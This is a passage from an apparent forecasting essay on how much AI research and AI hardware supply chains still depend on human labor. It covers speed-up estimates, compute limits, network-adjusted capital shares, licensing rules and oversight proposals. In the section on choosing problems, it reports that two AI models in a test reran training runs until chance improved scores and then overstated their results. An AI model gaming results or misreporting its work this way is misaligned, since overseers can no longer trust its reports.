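Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is twice the earlier speed, with AI as a plausible cause. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter for forecasting dependence on people. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated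 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

The amount of code is evidently a poor guide to the speed of research. Google and Anthropic both have AI write about nine tenths of their code, but one found no significant acceleration, while the other seems to be moving almost twice as fast as before. Infobae reported from Anthropic's filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

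### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier because of METR's report. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches AI causing 80 percent of a doubling in speed, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model.

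Before they all settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
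| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in speed from each point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The main model gives a later date if it also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

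The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company and several would change together if METR's estimate turned out to be too high. For example, if Anthropic's acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused half of it, AI's effect would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

The results also depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose the share of work that Claude leads was 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. If it rises in a straight line, it will reach 90 percent around November 2027. If it follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, it will reach 90 percent by early February 2027. Two data points can't show which curve is right. Either way, people would still supervise that 90 percent of the work.

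The group's forecasts have erred in both directions. Its *AI 2027* scenario described progress from 2025 to 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Their subsequent forecasts were too slow. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The November dates are worth taking seriously as a warning that research could change quickly, but revisions this large suggest a wider range than a single year.

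### Computing power for experiments

New ideas for training AI are of little use until someone tests them, and testing requires chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. With C fixed, ten times as much labor makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. Anthropic would have needed about 2.6 times as much labor to make progress 1.7 times as fast without more computing power.

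Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase its computing power along with its labor. If both double, progress doubles, but labor accounts for only 55 percent of the acceleration, and some of that labor could come from new staff. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, which means AI would have sped up progress by a factor of at most about 1.4. That would weaken the main evidence for the AI Futures Project's new dates.

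Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerns the experiments run before the finished models are trained. A better reply is that AI can also choose better experiments, so researchers learn more from each chip-hour. And if Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made them more useful, some of the progress made with those chips is due to AI.

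If research needs chips in proportion to AI labor, it can't keep accelerating much faster than the supply of chips. Huxiu notes that large training runs take months and that data centers take years to build. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Chip supply could still become a limit after that.

The Decoder describes Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI does all the work of improving itself and only computing power limits the pace. In that case, slow progress would not show that people were still needed.

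### Dividing the research among many AI systems

Even with enough chips, some experiments have to wait for earlier results, as in the example of next month's chip. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that researchers working at the same time also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine their findings.

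Suppose a laboratory runs experiments that each take a week, and each design depends on the previous result. The laboratory gets 52 rounds a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. The larger group can try more variants in each round, but eventually most of them will be nearly identical. Faster chips could shorten each round, and better coordination among agents could make more of the variants useful.

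Trammell considers how fast the ability to divide up research would have to improve. If it grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models of self-improvement still hold. If it grows more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, only later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate only once.

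Nobody knows which case applies. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything its predecessors learned and read all their code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, and still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, which reduces the benefit of a larger team. To measure this limit, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

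This limit is directly relevant to dependence on people only if people coordinate the agents. If researchers assign the agents' work, their time is the bottleneck, and progress would stop if they left. Agents that divide the work themselves could do research without people, even if slowly.

### Choosing which problems matter

The strongest evidence that AI research still needs people comes from tests in which AI had to do a whole project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. Their results were compared with those of a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have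 copied older methods to do so. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both models also reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated the results in their write-ups. A laboratory that relied on them without human checks would have adopted a useless technique. Newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training but still couldn't fully match it, so models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

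Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports a similar test by the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They gave an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished or recently submitted papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors then scored its work two out of six on one project and one out of six on the other. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. It did badly because it settled on a hypothesis too early, seldom went back when a method failed and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused.

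Some experts replied that a system with stricter controls would have avoided part of this. Two papers and one technique are a very small sample, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models. AI's judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic took records of research sessions, cut them off just before a researcher made a wrong turn, and asked its models for the next step. Its best model in November 2025 chose a better step than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and a newer one did so 64 percent of the time by April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

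The 64 percent figure overstates how AI compares with researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was about to make a mistake. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing which problem to work on, and Anthropic says Claude has not yet shown the taste to tell which problems matter most.

The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on this question. When Lifland and colleagues fit their main model to the 1.7 estimate, it typically puts AI's research judgment in September 2026 level with a median human researcher's. The results from Epoch AI and Princeton are hard to reconcile with that. Either the tests missed what AI can do when people set up the work well, or the speed-up came mainly from faster programming and more experiments, with people still providing the judgment. The second explanation fits Google's figures better, and it would make the February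 2027 date too early.

### Readings to watch through 2028

The most useful measurements for the next two years are those that would differ if AI research no longer needed people. The thresholds below are rough judgments.

| Reading | Latest value | Points toward independence | Points toward continued dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fully autonomous pull requests | 12% | Above 80%, with no more serious faults | Below 40% |
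| AI's share of the gain from a human paper it hasn't seen | 15% | 100% on several papers, reported accurately | Below 50% |
| Work that Claude leads, with outside researchers checking the ratings | 26%, rated by Anthropic's models | Above 90%, and supervisors' changes rarely help | Levels off below 60% |
| Slowdown when technical staff leave for 180 days | No published trial | Less than 25% | More than 75% |

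The 180-day trial would outweigh the other three. A company that found it too risky could start smaller by letting AI run a random half of its new projects for two months without any human instruction. Researchers who didn't know which projects AI had run could then grade the results. They would also have to grade the choice of problem, because AI could otherwise do well by picking easy ones.

A forecaster would learn almost nothing from a rise in the share of AI-written code from 90 to 99 percent, and somewhat more from a larger speed-up in research. If research became 50 times faster, human work that has to happen in sequence could take at most 2 percent of the time the research originally took. That work could still be essential, but there would be a strong commercial reason to automate it, and fewer tasks would remain to be automated.

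If the speed-up instead stalls at two or three times, the next step is to find out what is limiting research. If agents have designed thousands of experiments and are waiting for chips to run them, more staff would not help, and people may already be unnecessary. But if chips sit idle while agents wait for researchers to choose among their proposals, and laboratories keep raising their pay offers to researchers with good judgment, human work is the limit.

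## Tracing human work through the making of AI hardware

An AI laboratory that needed no staff would still need chips, electricity and data centers. People produce and maintain all of these, so the laboratory would depend on people until that work was automated too. Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that 30 percent of the chip stock wears out each year. At that rate, if chip factories stopped, the laboratory would have only about 17 percent of its chips left after five years.

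### Where people work in the supply chain

The table traces AI hardware from mining to repair. The figures come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and a more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The output shares cover whole US industries, so most of the work they include is unrelated to AI.

| Stage | What people do | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Drill, haul ore, run smelters | Mining is about 1% of output |
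| Chip-making equipment | Assemble and adjust precision machines | All machinery is 1.1% of output |
| Chips and servers | Keep the factories running, assemble and test servers | All electronics is 1.1% of output |
| Data center construction | Pour concrete, wire buildings, install cooling | All construction is 4.7% of output |
| Electricity | Build and maintain power stations and lines | An eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts |
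| Repair | Find and replace failed parts | Usually counted within other stages |

Construction is the largest of these industries. An eight-chip server costs about $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking brings the total to about $425,000. Roughly a third of a data center's cost is therefore outside the servers, and much of that pays for work on the building site. Employment figures for the AI part of each stage are harder to find. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people work in the whole chain.

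### The network-adjusted capital share

A company with few employees may buy from suppliers with many. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by measuring how much of each dollar spent on a good goes to capital across the whole supply chain. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, calls the rest embodied labor. For a cup of coffee, that includes the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who made the truck.

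Suppose a data center operator sells $100 of AI services. It buys chips from a chipmaker, which buys machines from an equipment maker that needs no suppliers.

| Firm | Sales | Wages | Paid to capital | Paid to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center operator | $100 | $10 | $30 | $60 |
| Chipmaker | $60 | $15 | $30 | $15 |
| Equipment maker | $15 | $9 | $6 | $0 |

The three firms pay $34 in wages and $66 to capital, so the network-adjusted capital share of the AI services is 66 percent. The operator alone looks more automated, because 75 percent of what it has left after paying its supplier, $30 of $40, goes to capital. If the operator replaced all its staff with software and kept the money it had paid them, the network-adjusted share would rise only to 76 percent, because workers at the two suppliers would still receive the other 24 percent.

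Real supply chains contain loops, since equipment makers also buy chips. The general formula handles these:

n = k + a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + …

Here n is a firm's network-adjusted share, k is the part of each dollar of sales that goes to its own capital, a₁ is the part it spends at its first supplier, and n₁ is that supplier's network-adjusted share. For the chipmaker, n is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.6. When purchases between firms form loops, an analyst solves the equations for all the firms at once. An n of 100 percent means nobody anywhere in the chain receives a wage.

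The share paid to workers also matters for growth. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) follows each dollar until it reaches workers, and finds that productivity improvements add up at each step. Suppose an industry buys only its own products and spends half its revenue on wages. A dollar then takes two steps on average to reach a worker, and a 1 percent yearly improvement in the industry's productivity makes consumption grow by 2 percent a year. If wages are a tenth of revenue, the dollar takes ten steps on average and consumption grows by 10 percent a year. That growth would still depend on the workers who receive that tenth.

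How equipment is counted can change the result a great deal. National accounts usually record chips as an investment, so the $60 the operator spends on replacing old chips would count as its income from capital. A calculation that traced only supplies and services would put the operator's share at 90 percent and leave out every worker at the chipmaker and the equipment maker.

### The readings for 2026

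Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows the network-adjusted share for electronics manufacturing and for whichever sector has the highest share. In the latest available readings, from July 1, 2026, the electronics share was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The Lab classed both as neutral, meaning they fell between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the outcomes predicted by its simulations, which were based on data up to 2019. It describes the readings only in words, so a forecaster can't tell how far either share is from 100%.

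The readings are evidence against the idea that electronics production already needed almost no paid labor. They are weaker evidence about AI hardware in particular, because the most detailed US industry tables describe 2017 and the less detailed ones group AI chips with other electronics. US tables also exclude the wages that foreign suppliers pay, and many of the most advanced chips are made abroad.

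A rise in capital's share would be ambiguous too. Carollo and colleagues found that the data center boom had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Suppose the chipmaker in the example charges $90 instead of $60 for the same chips, and the operator passes on the increase by charging $130. Capital's share rises from 66 to 74 percent, although everyone does the same work.

### Estimating the chain stage by stage

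A better estimate would cover AI's own supply chain. Researchers could divide the work into application development, chip design, chip fabrication, chip-making equipment, data center construction and electricity generation. For each stage, they would measure the share of sales that goes to wages, to capital and to each supplier, including equipment suppliers. The formula would then combine the stages. Repeating this every year would show whether human work was shrinking, and at which stages.

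This question is about the present, so answering it doesn't require guessing what future AI will be able to do, and different teams could study different stages. It is hard to decide how much of each supplier's work to attribute to AI. If a copper mine employs 1,000 people and 2 percent of its copper ends up in data centers, about 20 of the jobs belong to the AI supply chain, but few mining companies know where their copper goes. Company accounts and government tables of occupations by industry provide much of the data needed. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the whole chain, or for how its labor share has changed.

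The national labor share doesn't show whether making AI hardware depends on people, because it also counts workers in unrelated jobs. Albrecht imagines that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that the remaining 15 percent of spending goes to things with at least 30 percent human labor in them, such as elder care, surgery and live performance. Workers would still receive at least 4.5 percent of all spending. But if those workers were all nurses and musicians, chip factories could keep running without them.

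### Whether machines will do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), people eventually stop being necessary. For each kind of work, Restrepo defines α as the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work. He assumes that α is finite for all work, including physical work, because computers can control machines. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

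Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Examples might be producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. If people alone did one of these, that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until replacing people was worthwhile at any finite α. Machines therefore end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep other work that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality.

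In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing needed to replace everything people do, and A converts computing into output. If H and Q are both 1,000 units, people produce half of output. If Q grows to 99,000 while H stays the same, they produce 1 percent, so output would fall by only that much if they all left. Their wages stay positive because replacing them would still take computing, but labor's share of income shrinks toward zero as Q grows.

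In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2020) also find that labor's share falls to zero, provided that robots can produce more robot services. In a 2021 version of the paper, they stress that this production has to be profitable as well as technically possible.

For AI hardware, the biggest gap in Restrepo's model is that it takes the growth of computing power as given. It leaves out work such as mining copper and building chip factories, so it can't show whether that work needs people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, urge economists to model the production of computing power too. They note that yearly improvement in microprocessors slowed from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of computer vision, which estimated that employing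 people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### The objection from Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as picking up a cable, can take far more computing than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this difference to Restrepo's equations. If some essential physical task has an infinite α, people always have to do it. With σ at 1 and physical work weighted at one half, workers keep half of all income forever. The economy would produce nothing without people, but it could still grow by about 10 percent a year if computing power grew by 22 percent a year.

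If physical work can be automated but takes a huge amount of computing, people stay essential only for a limited time. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and machines can take over the physical work after 92 years. The example seems to contain an error. It uses 10^22 operations a year for the world's AI computing capacity, but that figure is per second. Correcting it cuts the wait to about six years for the half million workers in the example. For a billion workers, the wait would be about 44 years at Bara's growth rate for computing, or about seven if computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year, which is unlikely to last.

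The objection therefore depends mostly on whether some tasks are impossible for machines. Bara assumes that some are, without much evidence, and human brains do all of these tasks with a finite amount of computation. Robots' poor hands, their breakdowns and the cost of installing them in millions of different places are more plausible obstacles, and Lee emphasizes these.

Binder replies that well-controlled machines can already do skilled physical work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. AI that can do all remote work could replace the human operators. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if it worked at a quarter of a person's speed and spent half its time under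 repair, it would pay for itself in 48 weeks. The robot's price is unlikely to keep people essential, though poor reliability could.

Binder calculates from US industry tables that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with existing production methods. In the more detailed calculation, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much. Data centers make up 0.5 percent of this economy's output, construction 19.5 percent and machinery 17.1 percent, so growth this fast would require robots that can do the work on building sites and in machine shops.

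These growth rates assume full automation, so they are not evidence that it will happen. Binder also estimates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, and people would be essential throughout.

### Robots in factories and on building sites

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. At that rate, the number in use would double about every eight years, far slower than in Binder's automated economy.

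China installed 354,000 of the new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electrical and electronics factories installed 96,400 of these, up 16 percent, and metal and machinery factories installed 78,700, up 44 percent. The increase in metal and machinery matters more for self-replication because those industries make the parts of other machines. But the Federation expects the Chinese market to grow by an average of only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

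These figures mostly count machines that repeat a fixed set of movements, and they leave out how many people still work beside the machines. They show that the boom had not started by 2025, but that does not refute Binder, who expects it to start only once AI can do all cognitive work.

Companies are still competing for construction workers. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, are leaving for data center sites that pay at least three times as much. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimates that US construction as a whole needs 349,000 more workers in 2026. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that the competition is also raising building costs for homes and other businesses. Developers would hardly pay triple wages if robots could do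 the wiring for less, so this part of the chain clearly depends on people currently.

### Work that the payments don't reveal

A network-adjusted share of 100 percent would not prove that people were unnecessary, because some essential work earns no wage. Suppose the owner of the equipment maker replaces all the staff with robots but still decides which machines to design, without taking a salary. All the firm's income then counts as a return on capital. If the robots can't make those decisions, the firm will soon have nothing new to sell once the owner leaves. The same applies to shareholders who choose where to build the next chip factory, and to volunteers who maintain free software that the factory uses.

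A few specialists could also be essential even though their pay is a tiny share of sales. Suppose an AI hardware industry has sales of $500 billion, and robots do everything except adjust the most delicate chip-making machines. The 2,000 engineers who can do that earn $500,000 each, or $1 billion in total. The network-adjusted share is 99.8 percent, yet production would stop without the engineers. Their pay can stay this low because it reflects what one more engineer would add, which is little when there are already enough.

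If they became scarce, their pay should rise. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques (2025) argue in *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* that growth needs a scarce input that digital technology can't duplicate, and that income shifts toward it as ordinary labor and capital become abundant. The measure would then start to fall, but only after the shortage had begun. To find such people earlier, researchers could ask each supplier which jobs would halt production if nobody did them, how many people can do each one, and how long it would take to train a replacement.

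## Judging whether dependence would be kept by choice

Some jobs would halt production if nobody did them because they require human skill. Others would halt it only because a law or a customer insists on a person. If AI learned to do all the essential work, the second kind of dependence could continue, and a forecaster needs a separate probability for it:

chance that dependence lasts = (1 − c) + c × k

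Here c is the chance that AI and robots will be able to do all essential work by a given date, and k is the chance that, if they can, people will still keep themselves essential.

Suppose two forecasters each give an 80 percent chance that dependence will last through 2035. The first thinks AI probably won't be capable enough, and puts c at 25 percent and k at 20 percent. The second thinks AI probably will be capable enough but expects laws to hold it back, and puts c at 80 percent and k at 75 percent. If governments then repeal those laws, the first forecaster's estimate falls only to 75 percent, while the second's falls to 20. If engineers instead show that machines can do everything, the first forecaster's estimate falls to 20 percent and the second's to 75.

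If AI depends on people by choice, that dependence can end within days, when a legislature votes, a court strikes down a rule or a competitor stops employing people, whereas dependence caused by a technical obstacle lasts until somebody solves it.

### Licenses, liability, oversight and taste

Licensing laws reserve some work for people. In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe medicine. Utah has a program under which officials can waive laws for AI companies, and in January 2026 the state let an AI chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history, checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and either renews it or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctors reviewed every renewal at first, but in July the company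 behind the chatbot expected to end that review soon.

In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program. The board's head said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news, and that the state had told them they had no say. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

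In October, Utah went further and authorized an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, though doctors must still review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, describes pilots by four companies and notes that two large health systems have signed on. Licensing laws still apply outside these pilots, but Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

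Utah's waivers come close to the permission test because they suspend the legal requirement. If Utah published how often doctors changed the AI's decisions, and whether patients did worse after the reviews ended, forecasters could see whether the doctors had been catching mistakes or only satisfying the law. The results would apply only to simple cases, because the AI passes harder ones to a doctor.

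Liability works less directly, by giving companies a reason to pay someone to catch AI's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The decision does not bind other courts.

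Dependence kept by choice can fade without any change in the law. Suppose a human check costs $2 per case and prevents one $500 mistake in every 200 cases. The check saves an average of $2.50 per case, so the company keeps the checker. If the AI improves until it makes that mistake once in 400 cases, the check saves only $1.25 per case, and the company has a reason to drop it.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can supervise and override them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service revised in October 2026, gives starting dates for this duty of December 2, 2027, for systems in listed high-risk fields and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

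In 2026, lawmakers postponed the start of the oversight duty for the listed fields by 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They didn't change the duty, according to Mills (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave the EU more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Even once it applies, the duty may preserve few jobs, because one person can supervise a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

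Customers may also prefer work done by people. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* cites a 2020 study by Granulo and colleagues, in which consumers often said they preferred goods made by people to goods made by robots. Governments can't repeal this preference as they could a law, but consumers may not act on it if robot-made goods are much cheaper. It also mainly protects work that customers can see, and they rarely see repairs at a power station.

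### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Keeping people essential by choice could mean giving up a great deal of growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, estimates how much by comparing two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers and can make more of themselves. The production equations are:

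Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is ordinary capital, A is technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, which depends on how much computing power the economy has built, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. Without people, output falls to zero in Tool World but not in Agent World.

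AI also affects research. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, while in Agent World each AI researcher does the work of one to 20 people. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The table also shows the output that each growth rate would produce by 2045, starting from 100.

| Case | Mean growth per year | Output in 2045 | Median growth per year | Output in 2045 |
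|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 143 | 1.8% | 143 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 149 | 2.0% | 149 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 309 | 4.6% | 246 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World on average. In different places, Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three, 3.6 and nearly four times as large as Tool World's. But the mean growth rates imply that it would be only about 2.1 times as large, and the medians about 1.7 times.

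The larger figures come from averaging the size of the economy across simulations, which gives a few extreme results a lot of weight. Suppose the growth gap is 2.5 points in nine simulations and 15.5 points in a tenth, for an average of 3.8 points. Agent World ends up about 1.6 times as large as Tool World in the nine cases and about 17 times as large in the tenth, so the average is 3.2. Agent World can therefore be three times as large on average even if the difference is much smaller in most simulations.

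### What the comparison says about the price

Sytsma also calculates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025's annual output to justify choosing it. This range counts only the years to 2045 and discounts future output by 8 percent a year. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the small chance of an enormous boom. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma considers the price through 2045 fairly modest, given that the benefits might include preventing human extinction.

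The model may overstate how much growth people would give up by keeping AI dependent on them. It assumes that agents are safe and substitute perfectly for people, and that the economy adopts them without unemployment or political resistance. For these reasons, Sytsma presents Agent World as an upper bound. But growth could exceed the model's estimates if AI made research much easier.

Tool World is also a very restrictive way to keep people essential, since its AI can't do any task alone and adds only 0.2 points to growth. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 5.4 percent in 2030, close to the Agent World average, while people still do most of the work. The 3.8-point gap is therefore better read as the growth lost by banning autonomous AI altogether. A rule that kept people only in certain roles, such as approving new chip factories, might reduce growth much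 less.

One of Sytsma's results seems to contradict this, but it doesn't show what would happen if agents were plentiful and a law reserved a tenth of research jobs for people. The simulated economy eventually grows far faster when agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, and gains little when their share is smaller. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But agents make up a small share in the model when computing power is scarce or agents need a lot of it, and those conditions slow growth anyway.

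### Who would pay under competition

RAND calculates its price as if a single planner decided for the whole economy. In practice, whoever keeps people in the work may pay for it while others benefit. Suppose two online pharmacies each renew a million prescriptions a year, and a doctor's review costs $4. If the law requires review, both pharmacies pay for it and can pass the cost on to patients. If it doesn't, a pharmacy that keeps its doctors spends $4 million a year more than a rival that drops them, and patients may not notice that its service is safer.

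Countries face a similar problem. If two economies start at the same size and grow at the median rates for Tool World and Agent World, the Agent World economy will produce 62 percent of their combined output by 2045. The country that chose Tool World would lose economic and perhaps military power. If the main danger is an AI catastrophe that crosses borders, that country would also gain little safety, because its rival could still cause one. Sytsma doesn't model trade, conflict or the spread of technology between countries, but does name competitive pressure as a reason for rapid deployment.

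Dependence on people is also harder to preserve when many countries must each choose to keep it. Suppose each of ten countries has a 90 percent chance of keeping a ban on unsupervised chip factories through 2035. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35 percent, and an industry that sells worldwide could need only one country without the ban. Countries often copy each other or sign agreements, so the true figure could be higher. Local services are easier to protect, since a patient in Ohio generally can't use a prescription system that only Utah allows.

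### Does competition wear the limits down?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society more than progress in AI's capabilities will, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, two of them argued that AI's spread in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

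Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every limit, however. They criticize bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want to find ways to test drugs faster. Their argument supports the view that dependence would end later, but it gives little reason to expect that people would keep themselves essential forever.

The opposing view is that AI will remove such limits. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacles that organizations and regulators create. Another version of this view is based on competition and doesn't require superintelligence. Sytsma cites the independent researcher Gwern, who argued in 2019 that AI agents inherently outperform AI tools. If so, companies that keep a person in every decision will lose business to those that don't, and they will press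 governments to relax the rules.

Utah went from renewals to first-time prescriptions within ten months, over the objections of its licensing board, so a profession's legal protection can weaken quickly. But the pilots cover a narrow part of medicine, and doctors still had to review every acne prescription. Competition is likely to reduce dependence on people faster in software and chip-making, where customers rarely know or care whether a person did the work. Since those industries also build AI, k should be lower for AI's supply chain than for hospitals or courts.

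### The British proposal

An international agreement could change what competition rewards, because no country would fall behind by keeping a rule that its rivals also kept. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

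- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. His proposal followed a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which he read to members of Parliament. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

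So far this is a proposal with no treaty text, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Even a binding agreement on control might not keep output dependent on people. A country could satisfy the first guardrail while machines ran every mine and factory, as long as a small staff watched for problems and had the power to shut the machines down. If the staff went home, production would stop only if the rules required the machines to stop when nobody was watching. A forecaster should therefore check what any agreement requires when people are absent, as well as what powers it gives them.

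### Signs that chosen dependence is weakening

These signs would be reasons to change k:

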